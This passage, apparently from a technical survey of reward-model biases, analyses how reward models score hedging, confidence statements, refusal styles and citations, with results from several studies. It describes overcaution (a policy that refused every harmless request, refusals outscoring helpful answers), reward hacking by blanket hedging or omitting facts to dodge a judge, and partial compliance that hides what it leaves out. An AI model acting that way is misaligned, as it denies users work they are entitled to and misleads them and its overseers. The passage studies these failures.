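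The drop from 72.8% to 70.1% is small enough to be noise, and it didn't recur in the second policy. The corrected reward model's advantage of 7 to 8 points in both policies is more convincing. It suggests that a preference for length can interfere with following instructions, though the correction may have changed other things about the reward model. Shorter answers alone don't explain the gain, because subtracting points for length left the first policy at 65.5%. IFEval combines formatting requests with many other kinds of instruction, so the overall score doesn't measure how often a policy added formatting the user asked it to leave out.

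## Hedging and confident tone

Adding "I'm not sure, but" to an answer weakens its claim, whereas turning a sentence into a bullet point leaves the claim unchanged. Whether the hedged version deserves a higher score depends on whether the answer is right, so a reward model that adds or subtracts the same amount for every hedge will often be wrong.

### A target for hedged answers

Fein and colleagues set a target for questions that have a right answer. Call a correct answer C and an incorrect one I, and write +U when the answer comes with an expression of uncertainty. The scores should then satisfy

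$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I).$$

For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the four answers in this order might be "Canberra", "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra", "I'm not sure, but I think it's Sydney" and "Sydney".

The direct correct answer ranks first because a needless hedge may lead the reader to look up something that was already right, or to ignore it. The two hedged answers carry the same warning and differ only in correctness, so the correct one ranks higher. A hedged wrong answer should score above a direct wrong one because the warning may lead the reader to check. So a hedged correct answer should also score at least as high as a direct wrong one, and a reward model that reverses those two will select confident errors.

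The ordering assumes that the reward model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones to some degree, and it does not specify how far apart the scores should be. Because every step allows equality, a reward model that ignored hedges could satisfy it, but a policy trained on those scores would have no incentive to hedge.

Let $a = r(C) - r(C+U)$ be the cost of hedging a correct answer, and $b = r(I+U) - r(I)$ the benefit of hedging a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, hedging changes its expected score by $(1-p)b - pa$. This is positive when

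$$p < \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, hedging raises the expected reward whenever the answer is more likely to be wrong than right. If $b$ is three times $a$, hedging raises it whenever the answer has less than a 75% chance of being right, which might suit questions about medicine doses. If $b$ is zero or negative, hedging never raises it. If $a$ is zero and $b$ is positive, hedging raises it for every answer that could be wrong.

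### How annotators respond to tone

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. The models had hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors. The researchers also checked a subset themselves.

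| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers counted the most errors in the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers counted the fewest there. The crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive ones.

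The researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error, or about 60 per style of instruction if they divided them evenly. The rates for each style therefore have margins of error of roughly ten points, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. But neither the small sample nor the difference in length explains why the crowdworkers missed so much more in the assertive answers.

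Ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. This doesn't show that people reward assertiveness, since good answers may sound more assured.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found signs that annotators dislike uncertainty without liking emphasis. They searched four preference datasets for hedges and for emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In pairwise comparisons, annotators chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text. They chose plain text 9% more often than emphatic text.

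A reward model can learn to penalise hedging even if annotators don't mind it, because hedged answers may be wrong more often. Zhou and colleagues also asked nine language models exam questions, mostly with prompts that encouraged them to express their certainty. Emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%. Suppose annotators compare an emphatic and a hedged answer to the same question, and always prefer the correct one when only one is correct. If the two answers are right or wrong independently, only the emphatic answer is correct in 0.53 × 0.68, or 36%, of pairs, and only the hedged answer in 0.32 × 0.47, or 15%. As in the earlier example with lists, a reward model trained on these pairs with tone as its only input would learn a weight of ln(0.36/0.15), or about 0.9 points, in favour of emphasis.

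When training uses that weight as a reward, the policy can gain 0.9 points by replacing a hedge with an emphatic phrase while leaving the wrong answer unchanged.

### Early tests of reward models

Zhou and colleagues then tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant, a chatbot project. The model was trained on the same four datasets. The prompts asked for the capital of a country, and the responses used common phrases such as "I think it's". In a separate experiment, 25 people saw phrases like these and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

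| Wording | Mean reward | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86.3% |
| Emphatic | 0.82 | 89.4% |
| Hedged | −1.86 | 9.5% |

People treated plain and emphatic wording almost alike, but the reward model scored them 3.2 points apart. It scored plain wording 5.9 points above hedged wording, which corresponds to a 99.7% predicted chance that people prefer the plain version.

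The labels don't justify a weight that large. If hedged text wins about 45.5% of its comparisons with unhedged text, which is one reading of the 9% difference, the matching weight is less than 0.2 points. Hedges may matter more in one-line factual answers than in the longer texts typical of preference datasets. The responses in this test were also short and formulaic, so the order of the scores is more reliable than their exact values.

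Some prompts ask a model to state its confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line giving a confidence from 0 to 10 to answers from RewardBench. They had reward models score two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether annotators had preferred or rejected the answer. When the rejected answer had the high number and the preferred answer had the low one, the rejected answer scored higher than the preferred one far more often than it did without the numbers.

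Leng and colleagues proposed two changes to training. The first, PPO-M, gives an existing reward model some extra training before PPO begins. Each preference pair becomes four texts, because both the preferred answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$ appear with a high confidence $h$ and a low confidence $l$. The extra training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,h)-r(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(y_r,l)-r(y_r,h)\big).$$

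This teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the policy trains. It strips out the confidence statement, scores the bare answer as $\hat r$, and compares that score with a running average $\bar r$ of recent ones. The policy then receives

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

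where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 1.5 receives 1.9 if it states a confidence of 0.9, and 1.1 if it states 0.1. For an answer that scores 0.5, the same two statements give 0.1 and 0.9.

Neither method requires knowing which answers are correct, which makes both easy to use. But both count a preferred or high-scoring answer as correct, so a wrong answer with attractive formatting could earn a bonus for confidence. The PPO-C formula is also linear in $s$, so the stated confidence that earns the most reward is always 0 or 1, even when an honest estimate would be 0.6.

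Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from accuracy. To compute it, Leng and colleagues grouped answers by stated confidence, took the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. The table gives this error, with accuracy in brackets, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered without writing out its reasoning.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
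|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.208 (71.8%) | 0.093 (87.3%) | 0.461 (41.1%) |
| Standard PPO | 0.173 (76.4%) | 0.068 (91.1%) | 0.425 (46.5%) |
| PPO-M | 0.121 (77.1%) | 0.027 (89.8%) | 0.399 (47.0%) |
| PPO-C | 0.046 (77.0%) | 0.032 (90.6%) | 0.349 (44.6%) |

Both changes reduced the error relative to standard PPO on all six question sets in this setting, and accuracy stayed within three points. Scores on two general chat tests changed little.

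Leng and colleagues describe standard PPO as making calibration worse, but in these results calibration error was lower after PPO than before it on four of the six sets. If a policy nearly always states high confidence, its calibration error falls when its accuracy rises, even though its stated confidence is no more informative.

A lower calibration error doesn't mean that stated confidence is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. One measure of this is how often a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. On CommonsenseQA, it was 58.2% after standard PPO and 58.4% after PPO-C, although PPO-C cut the calibration error by almost three quarters. On TruthfulQA, it was 48.6% after PPO-C. So PPO-C seems to have lowered the policy's confidence on right and wrong answers alike, which gives readers a more accurate impression of its overall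 reliability but little help in judging any particular answer.

### Five reward models in 2026

Fein and colleagues retested the OpenAssistant model (called DeBERTa in the earlier table of model-style correlations) along with four newer reward models. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer had a direct version, which began "The answer is", and a hedged version, which began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The first two columns below are averages over the four sets.

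| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | Fall in accuracy when the correct answer has a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |

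All five preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones overall. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points (printed as "22.6%" in the paper). The results imply a drop from about 66% to 44%, or about a third in relative terms. At that accuracy, a hedged correct answer loses to a direct wrong one more often than it wins.

These reward models meet one part of the target by scoring direct correct answers above hedged correct ones. But for most of them, this preference depends little on whether they rank the unhedged answers correctly. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it hadn't.

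AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on PlausibleQA, where the wrong answers are deliberately plausible. It preferred hedged wrong answers to direct wrong ones 62.6% of the time. It preferred the direct version of the correct answer 85% of the time on questions it had ranked correctly, but only 24% of the time on the others. A reward model can therefore learn to favour hedges where its ranking is unreliable, although this model didn't do so on mathematics questions.

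DeBERTa scored plain wording 5.9 points above hedged wording in the test by Zhou and colleagues, yet its preference is the mildest of the five here. Its accuracy on direct answers was close to chance, so adding a hedge to the correct answer could not lower it much. That doesn't explain the first column, where correctness plays no part. The difference probably comes from the wording, since the 2024 test averaged over many phrases and this one used a single hedge. A developer should test several hedges. A neutral opening of the same length would also help, because a reward model might penalize any preamble before a short answer.

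In a version of the test by Leng and colleagues, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the answers. They then correlated the level that each reward model scored highest with whether the model had identified the right answer. The correlations ranged from 0.00 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, so the better reward models have some sense of when confidence is appropriate. (Fein and colleagues could also reduce the penalty for hedging by editing a reward model's internal activity, a method that belongs with the other corrections.)

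### Hedging as a way to gain reward

A reward that punishes errors heavily can create the opposite problem, because a policy can avoid errors by never fully committing to a claim. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) treats this as a common form of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better. The policy writes detailed image captions. An LLM judge that can read images compares each caption with a reference caption, checks each difference against the image, and records the errors. In one version, the reward is 1 minus the severity-weighted share of differences on which the policy made an error.

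Suppose the image shows a red awning. A caption that calls it orange is obviously wrong, but the judge may not penalize one that says it "might be red or orange". If the judge accepts such phrases, hedging a correct claim doesn't lower the score, and hedging a wrong one avoids a penalty. In the earlier notation, $a$ is zero and $b$ is large, so the policy should hedge everything.

*ClaimDiff-RL* has two defences. The judge's instructions count a hedge as an error when the image supports a definite claim. A separate penalty then multiplies the reward $R$:

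$$R \leftarrow R \cdot \exp\big(-c\,\max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\big).$$

Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of phrases such as "possibly", "might be" or "A or B", $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance that depends on the caption's length, and $c$ sets how strict the penalty is. Each phrase beyond the allowance multiplies the reward by $e^{-c}$. The table shows the multipliers for two illustrative values of $c$.

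| Phrases beyond the allowance | Multiplier if c = 0.1 | Multiplier if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Whether this penalty is enough to discourage hedging depends on how much reward the hedges gain. Suppose the judge finds ten differences and the caption makes an error of the highest severity on four of them, for a reward of 0.6. If the policy replaces those four claims with hedges that the judge misses, the reward rises to 1 before the penalty. If all four hedges are beyond the allowance, $c = 0.1$ lowers the reward to 0.67, which is still more than the policy gets for making the errors. With $c = 0.2$ the reward is 0.45, so the policy would get more by making the four errors openly. The break-even value of $c$ is about 0.13.

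The penalty is flawed because it counts phrases regardless of what the image shows. Apart from the allowance, it penalizes four honest hedges about a blurred sign as much as four evasive ones. The judge's check is better targeted, but it works only when the judge detects the hedge and can determine that the image settles the question. For text answers, a developer would need a reference answer or a source document in place of the image.

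If hedging doesn't raise a policy's reward, the policy may leave things out instead. In a test on 160 images without the ambiguity penalty, weighting all errors equally produced captions with an average of 2.18 false details and 0.49 missing facts. Weighting severe errors more heavily reduced the false details to 1.32 but raised the missing facts to 0.92. When the judge gave one overall score instead of listing errors, captions became much shorter during training and left out more. Vague wording is another way to avoid checkable claims, and the reward models in the paired-edit tests also favoured it too often.

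### When a hedge informs the reader

Zhou and colleagues tested whether people can use hedges in a game about obscure capital cities. Participants saw an answer from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin and chose whether to rely on it or look it up. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer and lost a point for relying on a wrong one. After each choice, they learned whether it had been right.

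When Marvin was emphatic about correct answers and hedged wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time, although few would have known the capitals. In another version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Participants were right 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% of the time in the next 30, when Marvin's wording again matched whether the answer was correct. Five hedged correct answers lowered accuracy further at first, to 66%, but participants then recovered to 98%.

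The experiment was small, with 25 participants per version before exclusions, and trivia about capitals is a narrow test. Still, the slower recovery suggests that misplaced confidence does more lasting harm than a needless hedge, which is a reason to make $b$ larger than $a$. People also relied on plain statements about as often as emphatic ones, so if training removes a hedge and leaves a plain statement, readers will probably take the answer as certain.

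A hedge is informative if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones, or if it identifies what the reader should check. With "The last train is at 23:40, but I'm not sure that applies on Sundays", only Sunday travellers need to check the time. "Train times may vary, so please check with the operator" would fit any question about any train, so it can't help readers decide when to check and mainly protects the writer from blame.

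A developer can test whether hedges carry information about correctness by comparing the accuracy of hedged and unhedged answers on questions with an answer key. If both groups are right 80% of the time, the hedges carry no such information. In the exam-question results from Zhou and colleagues, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%, so the hedges were informative, even though the emphatic answers were wrong nearly half the time.

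Precise wording doesn't guarantee a good hedge either. An invented confidence range, like the one in the earlier *RewardExplainer* example, looks more useful than "I'm not sure", but the number has no basis. To test a reward model for this, a developer could take a mix of right and wrong answers and write three versions of each, one with a specific, accurate hedge, one with a generic hedge and one with an invented range. When an answer is wrong about Sunday trains, the version with the accurate warning about Sundays should score highest.

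## Refusal style

A reward model's score for a refusal combines whether the policy should have declined at all with how well it declined. Suppose that on a harmless question, a helpful answer scores 2.0, a curt refusal 0.5, and a warm refusal with an apology and a reason 2.3. A developer may well want warm refusals to score higher than curt ones, but here the bonus for warmth (1.8 points) is larger than the penalty for not answering (1.5 points). Best-of-n selection would therefore choose the warm refusal over the answer the user should have received.

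A developer can measure the reward for refusal style separately from the decision about whether to answer, by comparing refusals that differ only in style on requests the policy should decline, and a plain, helpful answer with the best-worded refusal available on requests it should answer. If the refusal scores higher than the helpful answer, the reward for style has overridden the decision about whether to answer. This is a real risk because refusal wording was one of the features that predicted the preferred answer in parts of RewardBench 2.

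### Five ways to respond

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) sorted responses into five strategies. The table illustrates them with made-up answers to one of the study's questions, "What are some effective ways to create fire without matches?"

| Strategy | What the response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines and says nothing more | "I can't help with that." |
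| Refusal with an explanation | Declines and gives a reason | "I can't help with that, because fires can easily get out of control." |
| Redirection | Declines, then offers something related | "I can't explain that, but I can suggest how to keep matches dry on a trip." |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without mentioning that it leaves anything out | "People have long made fire using friction, sparks or sunlight. Results depend on the materials and the weather." |
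| Full compliance | Answers the question | "Scrape a ferro rod with the back of a knife over dry grass or birch bark, then add twigs as it catches." |

Zheng and colleagues count the first four as refusals, including partial compliance, which contains no statement of refusal.

### What users preferred

Each question in the study came with either a harmless motive or a malicious one. In the fire example, the participant was asked to imagine being a camper learning survival skills, or someone who might need to burn evidence of a crime. The 480 participants each put two questions to each of four chatbots, one with each motive, which gave 3,840 ratings. GPT-4o had written the answers in advance. One group received full answers to the harmless requests and refusals to the malicious ones, and another received the reverse.

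The table gives approximate average ratings out of 7, worked out from the regression results in the paper.

| Strategy | Satisfaction, harmless motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Ethical appropriateness, harmless motive | Ethical appropriateness, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
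| Refusal with an explanation | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

Partial compliance was clearly the best-liked type of refusal under both motives. On average, satisfaction was 1.4 points lower with partial compliance than with a full answer, and about 3.5 points lower with a direct refusal.

A second conclusion by Zheng and colleagues, that users with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than users with harmless ones, doesn't hold up. On average, users with malicious motives reacted less negatively to direct refusals, explanations and redirections, and were equally satisfied with partial compliance. The discrepancy comes from a regression term for whether the chatbot refused the right requests. In this design, motive and strategy together fully determine that term, so the separate coefficients mean little, because the regression could divide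 the effects among the three in infinitely many ways without changing the averages.

A reward model shouldn't be trained on user satisfaction alone, because participants with malicious motives were much more satisfied with a full answer than with any refusal. Asking about ethics instead wouldn't solve the problem. Participants rated a full answer to a malicious user 5.8 for ethical appropriateness and a direct refusal 4.1, even though they were told to consider how well the response avoided potential harm.

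These ratings are less alarming than they sound, because the full answers were not dangerous. The questions were neutral, and Zheng and colleagues screened the responses for harmful content. In one example, a malicious user asks how vaccines work in order to write a speech against them, and the chatbot explains. That answer is hard to object to, whatever the user's motive. The results therefore apply to requests that look harmless, and people might judge partial compliance very differently if it gave general information about making a weapon. Participants were also playing a role, and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in it.

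### Vagueness without saying so

Partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, can be less candid than an open refusal. They describe these responses as "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and GPT-4o was instructed not to mention any limitation. A camper who reads that results depend on the materials and the weather may conclude that nothing more specific is known. After an open refusal, the camper would at least know to look elsewhere.

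Participants don't seem to have noticed that partial compliance hides what it leaves out. They rated how transparent each response was about what to disclose, and partial compliance averaged 4.41, compared with 4.25 for refusals that gave a reason. The gap is small, but partial compliance should have scored well below refusals, which announce their omissions. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn not to penalize concealment.

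Users may have liked partial compliance because it gave them some information, or because it spared them from feeling refused. A paired edit could test these explanations by keeping the general information the same in both versions and adding a sentence such as "I've left out the specific steps" to one. If people liked the two versions about equally, a developer could get most of the benefit without deceiving users. None of the five strategies covers partial answers that disclose the omission, since redirection offers information on a different, safer topic.

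### What the reward models preferred

Zheng and colleagues had five open reward models and GPT-4o, acting as an LLM judge, score the same five kinds of response. The prompts were 45 questions of their own and 440 requests from another dataset that sound harmful but can be harmless in context. Each prompt appeared without a motive, with a harmless one and with a malicious one.

On the 45 neutral questions, most of the scorers' preferences depended strongly on the motive. They favoured full and partial compliance when the motive was harmless, and direct refusals and refusals with an explanation when it was malicious. On the harmful-sounding requests, the scorers' rankings differed. Two of the reward models, QRM-Gemma and Tulu, ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower.

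Across both sets, partial compliance was often the lowest-ranked style of refusal, and several reward models ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. Zheng and colleagues see this as a conflict with what users want. It does conflict with what users *like*, but that doesn't make the reward models wrong. OpenAI's written norms allow a plain refusal when the user states an illicit purpose, and the malicious motives in the study were stated outright. A low score for an answer that hides its omissions is also defensible. The clearer fault is that QRM-Gemma and Tulu ranked a full answer first even when a harmful-sounding request came with a malicious motive.

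The study also tested nine language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the same prompts. They used partial compliance less than the other refusal strategies, and least when the motive was malicious. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is partly because reward models steer training away from partial compliance. That's plausible, but the study used open reward models, and the companies behind the commercial models probably trained them with their own reward models.

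### Declining for lack of knowledge

A model may also decline because it doesn't know the answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues tested such refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (September 2026). Each of 599 participants rated answers to 18 general-knowledge questions. In one condition, nine answers were correct and nine were false. In the others, the system declined two or four of the questions, with or without a reason. The reason was that it couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.

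| Refusals out of 18 answers | Satisfaction with refusals, no reason (out of 5) | Satisfaction with refusals, with a reason | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 | +0.68 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 | +0.18 (not significant) |

The difference between the two rows was statistically significant, so frequency does seem to matter, possibly because participants who saw four refusals read each of the two stock reasons twice, and a reason repeated word for word looks like boilerplate. Reasons specific to each question might have kept their value, but the experiment didn't include any.

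A reward model usually can't account for how often the user has seen the same excuse, because it scores one answer at a time. A fixed bonus for giving a reason might be about right for a policy that rarely refuses and too large for one that refuses often.

Refusals did badly even when they gave a reason. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals in every condition that had both, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Nahar and colleagues warn that training on such preferences could teach a model to guess. These ratings would put a direct wrong answer ($I$ in the notation from the section on hedging) above an honest admission of ignorance, which should score higher.

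After seeing all 18 answers, participants rated the whole system on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and these ratings didn't differ significantly between the five conditions. Average satisfaction with the individual answers was 3.38 when the system never refused and 3.21 when it refused twice with reasons. The two refusals account for nearly all of that drop, since (3.38 − 1.91) × 2/18 is 0.16. Reward models learn from judgements of single answers, which showed the dislike of refusals more clearly than the ratings of the whole system did.

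Nahar and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Pasch, which found that users judged refusals made on ethical grounds much less favourably than ordinary answers. A developer can't tell from this result alone whether the refusals were unjustified, badly worded, or justified but unwelcome. Preference data should therefore include whether the request deserved a refusal, so that developers can leave out or relabel pairs in which a justified refusal lost.

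### A reward model that taught its policy to refuse everything

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how a gap in OpenAI's preference data produced a policy that refused every harmless request in its evaluation. Annotators rated four answers to each of several thousand prompts. Some prompts asked for unsafe content, while others came close but were harmless. The annotators' instructions called for diverse answers but didn't specify how many of the harmless prompts should include a bad refusal, and only about a third did. The data ended up with three times as many refusals marked good as marked bad.

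If each of those examples became one comparison and the reward model could not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, the formula from the section on formatting would give refusals a bonus of ln 3, or about 1.1 points. A real reward model can partly distinguish them, so the true effect was probably smaller. But Mu and colleagues found that refusals of harmless prompts scored almost as high as helpful answers.

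The safety data made up only 1% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. The rest contained no requests for unsafe content, so it presumably included few refusals that could have corrected the bias toward refusals. This resembles the experiment in which a few hundred biased pairs created a strong preference for bold text. Mu and colleagues fixed the problem by replacing one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The policy trained with the new reward model no longer refused everything, but it still refused about 15% of harmless requests.

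Annotators' habits also affected the style of refusals. When ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm, some annotators favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries.

### Writing the style down as rules

To avoid depending on such habits, Mu and colleagues broke the desired style into propositions, which are short true-or-false statements about an answer. They then specified which propositions should be true for each type of request. The table shows some of the propositions.

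| Proposition | Plain refusal (such as advice on committing a crime) | Gentle refusal (a user who mentions self-harm) |
|---|---|---|
| Apologises | Required, and brief | Required, and must acknowledge the user's feelings |
| States that it can't comply | Required | Desired |
| Adds anything beyond a brief refusal | Must be false | No rule |
| Criticises the user or the request | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
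| Encourages the user to seek professional help | Undesired | Required |
| Provides resources, such as web links | No rule | Better if false |

The rules contain no word limit. For plain refusals, the ban on additional content does that job.

A language model acts as grader and estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer. Write $\phi_i(p,c)$ for the estimate for proposition $i$, given prompt $p$ and answer $c$. The policy's reward is the ordinary reward model's score plus a weighted sum of these estimates:

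$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c).$$

(The sum also includes a few combined features, such as the probability that an answer meets all the rules for an ideal refusal.) To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four answers to each prompt. For a request that the policy should refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. For each pair in which the rules rank answer $a$ above answer $b$, the fitting minimises

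$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,a)\big),$$

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point.

Suppose the ordinary reward model scores an ideal refusal 1.0 and a preachy one 1.4. The rules must add at least 1.4 points more to the ideal refusal than to the preachy one. If the grader puts the probability of judgemental language at 0.05 for the first and 0.95 for the second, and nothing else differs, the weight on that proposition must be about −1.6 or lower. Each type of request has only about 20 weights, and fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

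### What the rules achieved

Mu and colleagues compared three policies of roughly GPT-4's size. They trained the first only on ordinary helpfulness data, the second on that data plus the corrected human safety ratings, and the third on the helpfulness data plus the rules.

| Training | Free of forbidden content (human evaluation) | Harmless requests not refused (human evaluation) | Free of forbidden content on 790 unsafe prompts from real users |
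|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The headline result is an F1 score, which combines the first two columns into an average that is pulled toward the lower one. It is 97.1 for the policy trained with rules, 91.7 for the one trained on human ratings and 95.8 for the one trained on helpfulness data alone. The score isn't much use for choosing between these policies, because one with no safety training beats one with plenty, and the gap between 97.1 and 95.8 is within the margin of error. The unsafe prompts from real users separate the policies better. On those prompts, the rules policy scored about four points lower on safety than the human-ratings policy, but in the human evaluation it avoided most of the unnecessary refusals. Whether that is a good trade depends on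 how dangerous the remaining failures are.

The results on style itself are more surprising. Mu and colleagues measured how often refusals had no stylistic faults, using smaller policies.

| Training (smaller policies) | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 0% |
| With the full set of human safety ratings | 93.8% |
| With human safety ratings on only 518 answers | 1.2% |
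| With rules | 76.7% |
| With outdated safety data | 0% |
| With outdated safety data and rules | 75.2% |

The full set of human ratings taught the ideal style more reliably than the rules did, even though the measurement used the same propositions as the rules, which should have favoured the rules. But the rules needed far less labelling. Mu and colleagues tuned the grader's prompts on 518 labelled answers, whereas human ratings on the same number of answers had almost no effect on style. (Different people labelled the two sets, so the comparison is rough.) The rules could also largely correct the style taught by an old dataset (bottom two rows).

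The method depends on a capable grader. The largest grader judged the propositions correctly 94% of the time on average, and the smallest only 44%. Smaller graders also led to more unnecessary refusals.

Rules make a refusal style easy to enforce, but someone still has to choose it. The 2024 rules defined the ideal plain refusal as a direct refusal with an apology, close to the kind that users in the study by Zheng and colleagues liked least. OpenAI's written norms have since moved towards a brief explanation followed by as much safe help as possible. For example, a reply that declines to explain how to bypass a car's immobiliser but suggests contacting a dealer with proof of ownership would break the 2024 rule against additional content and satisfy the later norm. With rule-based rewards, a developer could make that change by editing the rules, refitting the weights and retraining the policy.

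### Rewarding answers to harmless requests

Another way to discourage over-refusal is to score it separately. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (June 2026), Kim and Kumar trained a small reasoning model on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. On harmless prompts, the reward was the average of a score from a Skywork reward model, which was meant to encourage helpful answers, and a score from GPT-5-mini, which judged whether the answer was a refusal. About a tenth of the harmless prompts came from OR-Bench, a set of requests that are safe but likely to trigger refusals. Such prompts matter because a penalty for refusing has no effect if the model never refuses during training.

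An average of the reward model's and judge's scores is sensitive to their scales. If the reward model's scores on a prompt range over ten points and the judge's range over one, refusing lowers the average by at most half a point, which the policy could recover with slightly better formatting. A developer should put both scores on a comparable scale, then check that a plain answer scores higher than a well-worded refusal.

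The instructions for GPT-5-mini include a scale of refusal severity that again mixes whether a model declines with how it declines. An ordinary refusal is a 3, a refusal that dwells on policy is a 4, and one that scolds the user or rejects even safe related requests is a 5. This matters little on a harmless prompt, because all three are wrong. The definition of a 2 is more concerning because it covers "hedging or limited compliance". A judge that follows it could penalise an answer for admitting uncertainty, so a developer who reuses the scale should test it on answers that hedge because they are honestly uncertain.

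On harmful prompts, Kim and Kumar scored the final answer only on how little harmful content OpenAI's moderation tool detected in it. A polite refusal and a contemptuous one would earn about the same score unless the tool flagged the contempt. This part of the reward therefore trains the policy to avoid harmful content but not to refuse well.

Kim and Kumar's model outperformed their comparison runs on a combined measure of safety and willingness to answer, scoring 0.930 against 0.892 for standard training. The standard run used the same pair of scores on harmless prompts, so the improvement came from the paper's main idea of rewarding the model for exploring harmful possibilities in its reasoning before it gives a safe answer. They would have to repeat the training without the refusal judge to find out what it contributed.

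## Citations and the look of authority

A citation helps the reader only if the source backs the claim. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Adults who sleep less than six hours a night catch more colds [2]." Source 2 may not exist, may be about insomnia drugs, or may have looked for a connection between sleep and colds and found none.

A citation's presence, relevance and support for the claim are separate things to check. A program can count citations, and a title or web address gives some idea of relevance. Judging support requires reading the source, which most reward models and LLM judges can't do because they are given only the prompt and the answer.

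If an answer and its reference list stay the same, the scorer must give the same score whether the study behind the sleep claim found more colds among short sleepers or no difference. The scorer's training data may have included information about a famous paper, or a pattern of answers with many references being good. Otherwise, any score it adds for a citation rewards how the citation looks.

### Votes from general users and researchers

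*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from the public in a section of Chatbot Arena for chatbots that search the web, and added citation features to the style-control regression. For 800 conversations, it also used a language model to split the answers into claims and compare each claim with the web page cited for it. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar analysis on votes from researchers asking about scientific literature.

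| Feature | Search Arena coefficient | SciArena coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (combined with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | −0.154 (combined with irrelevant) |
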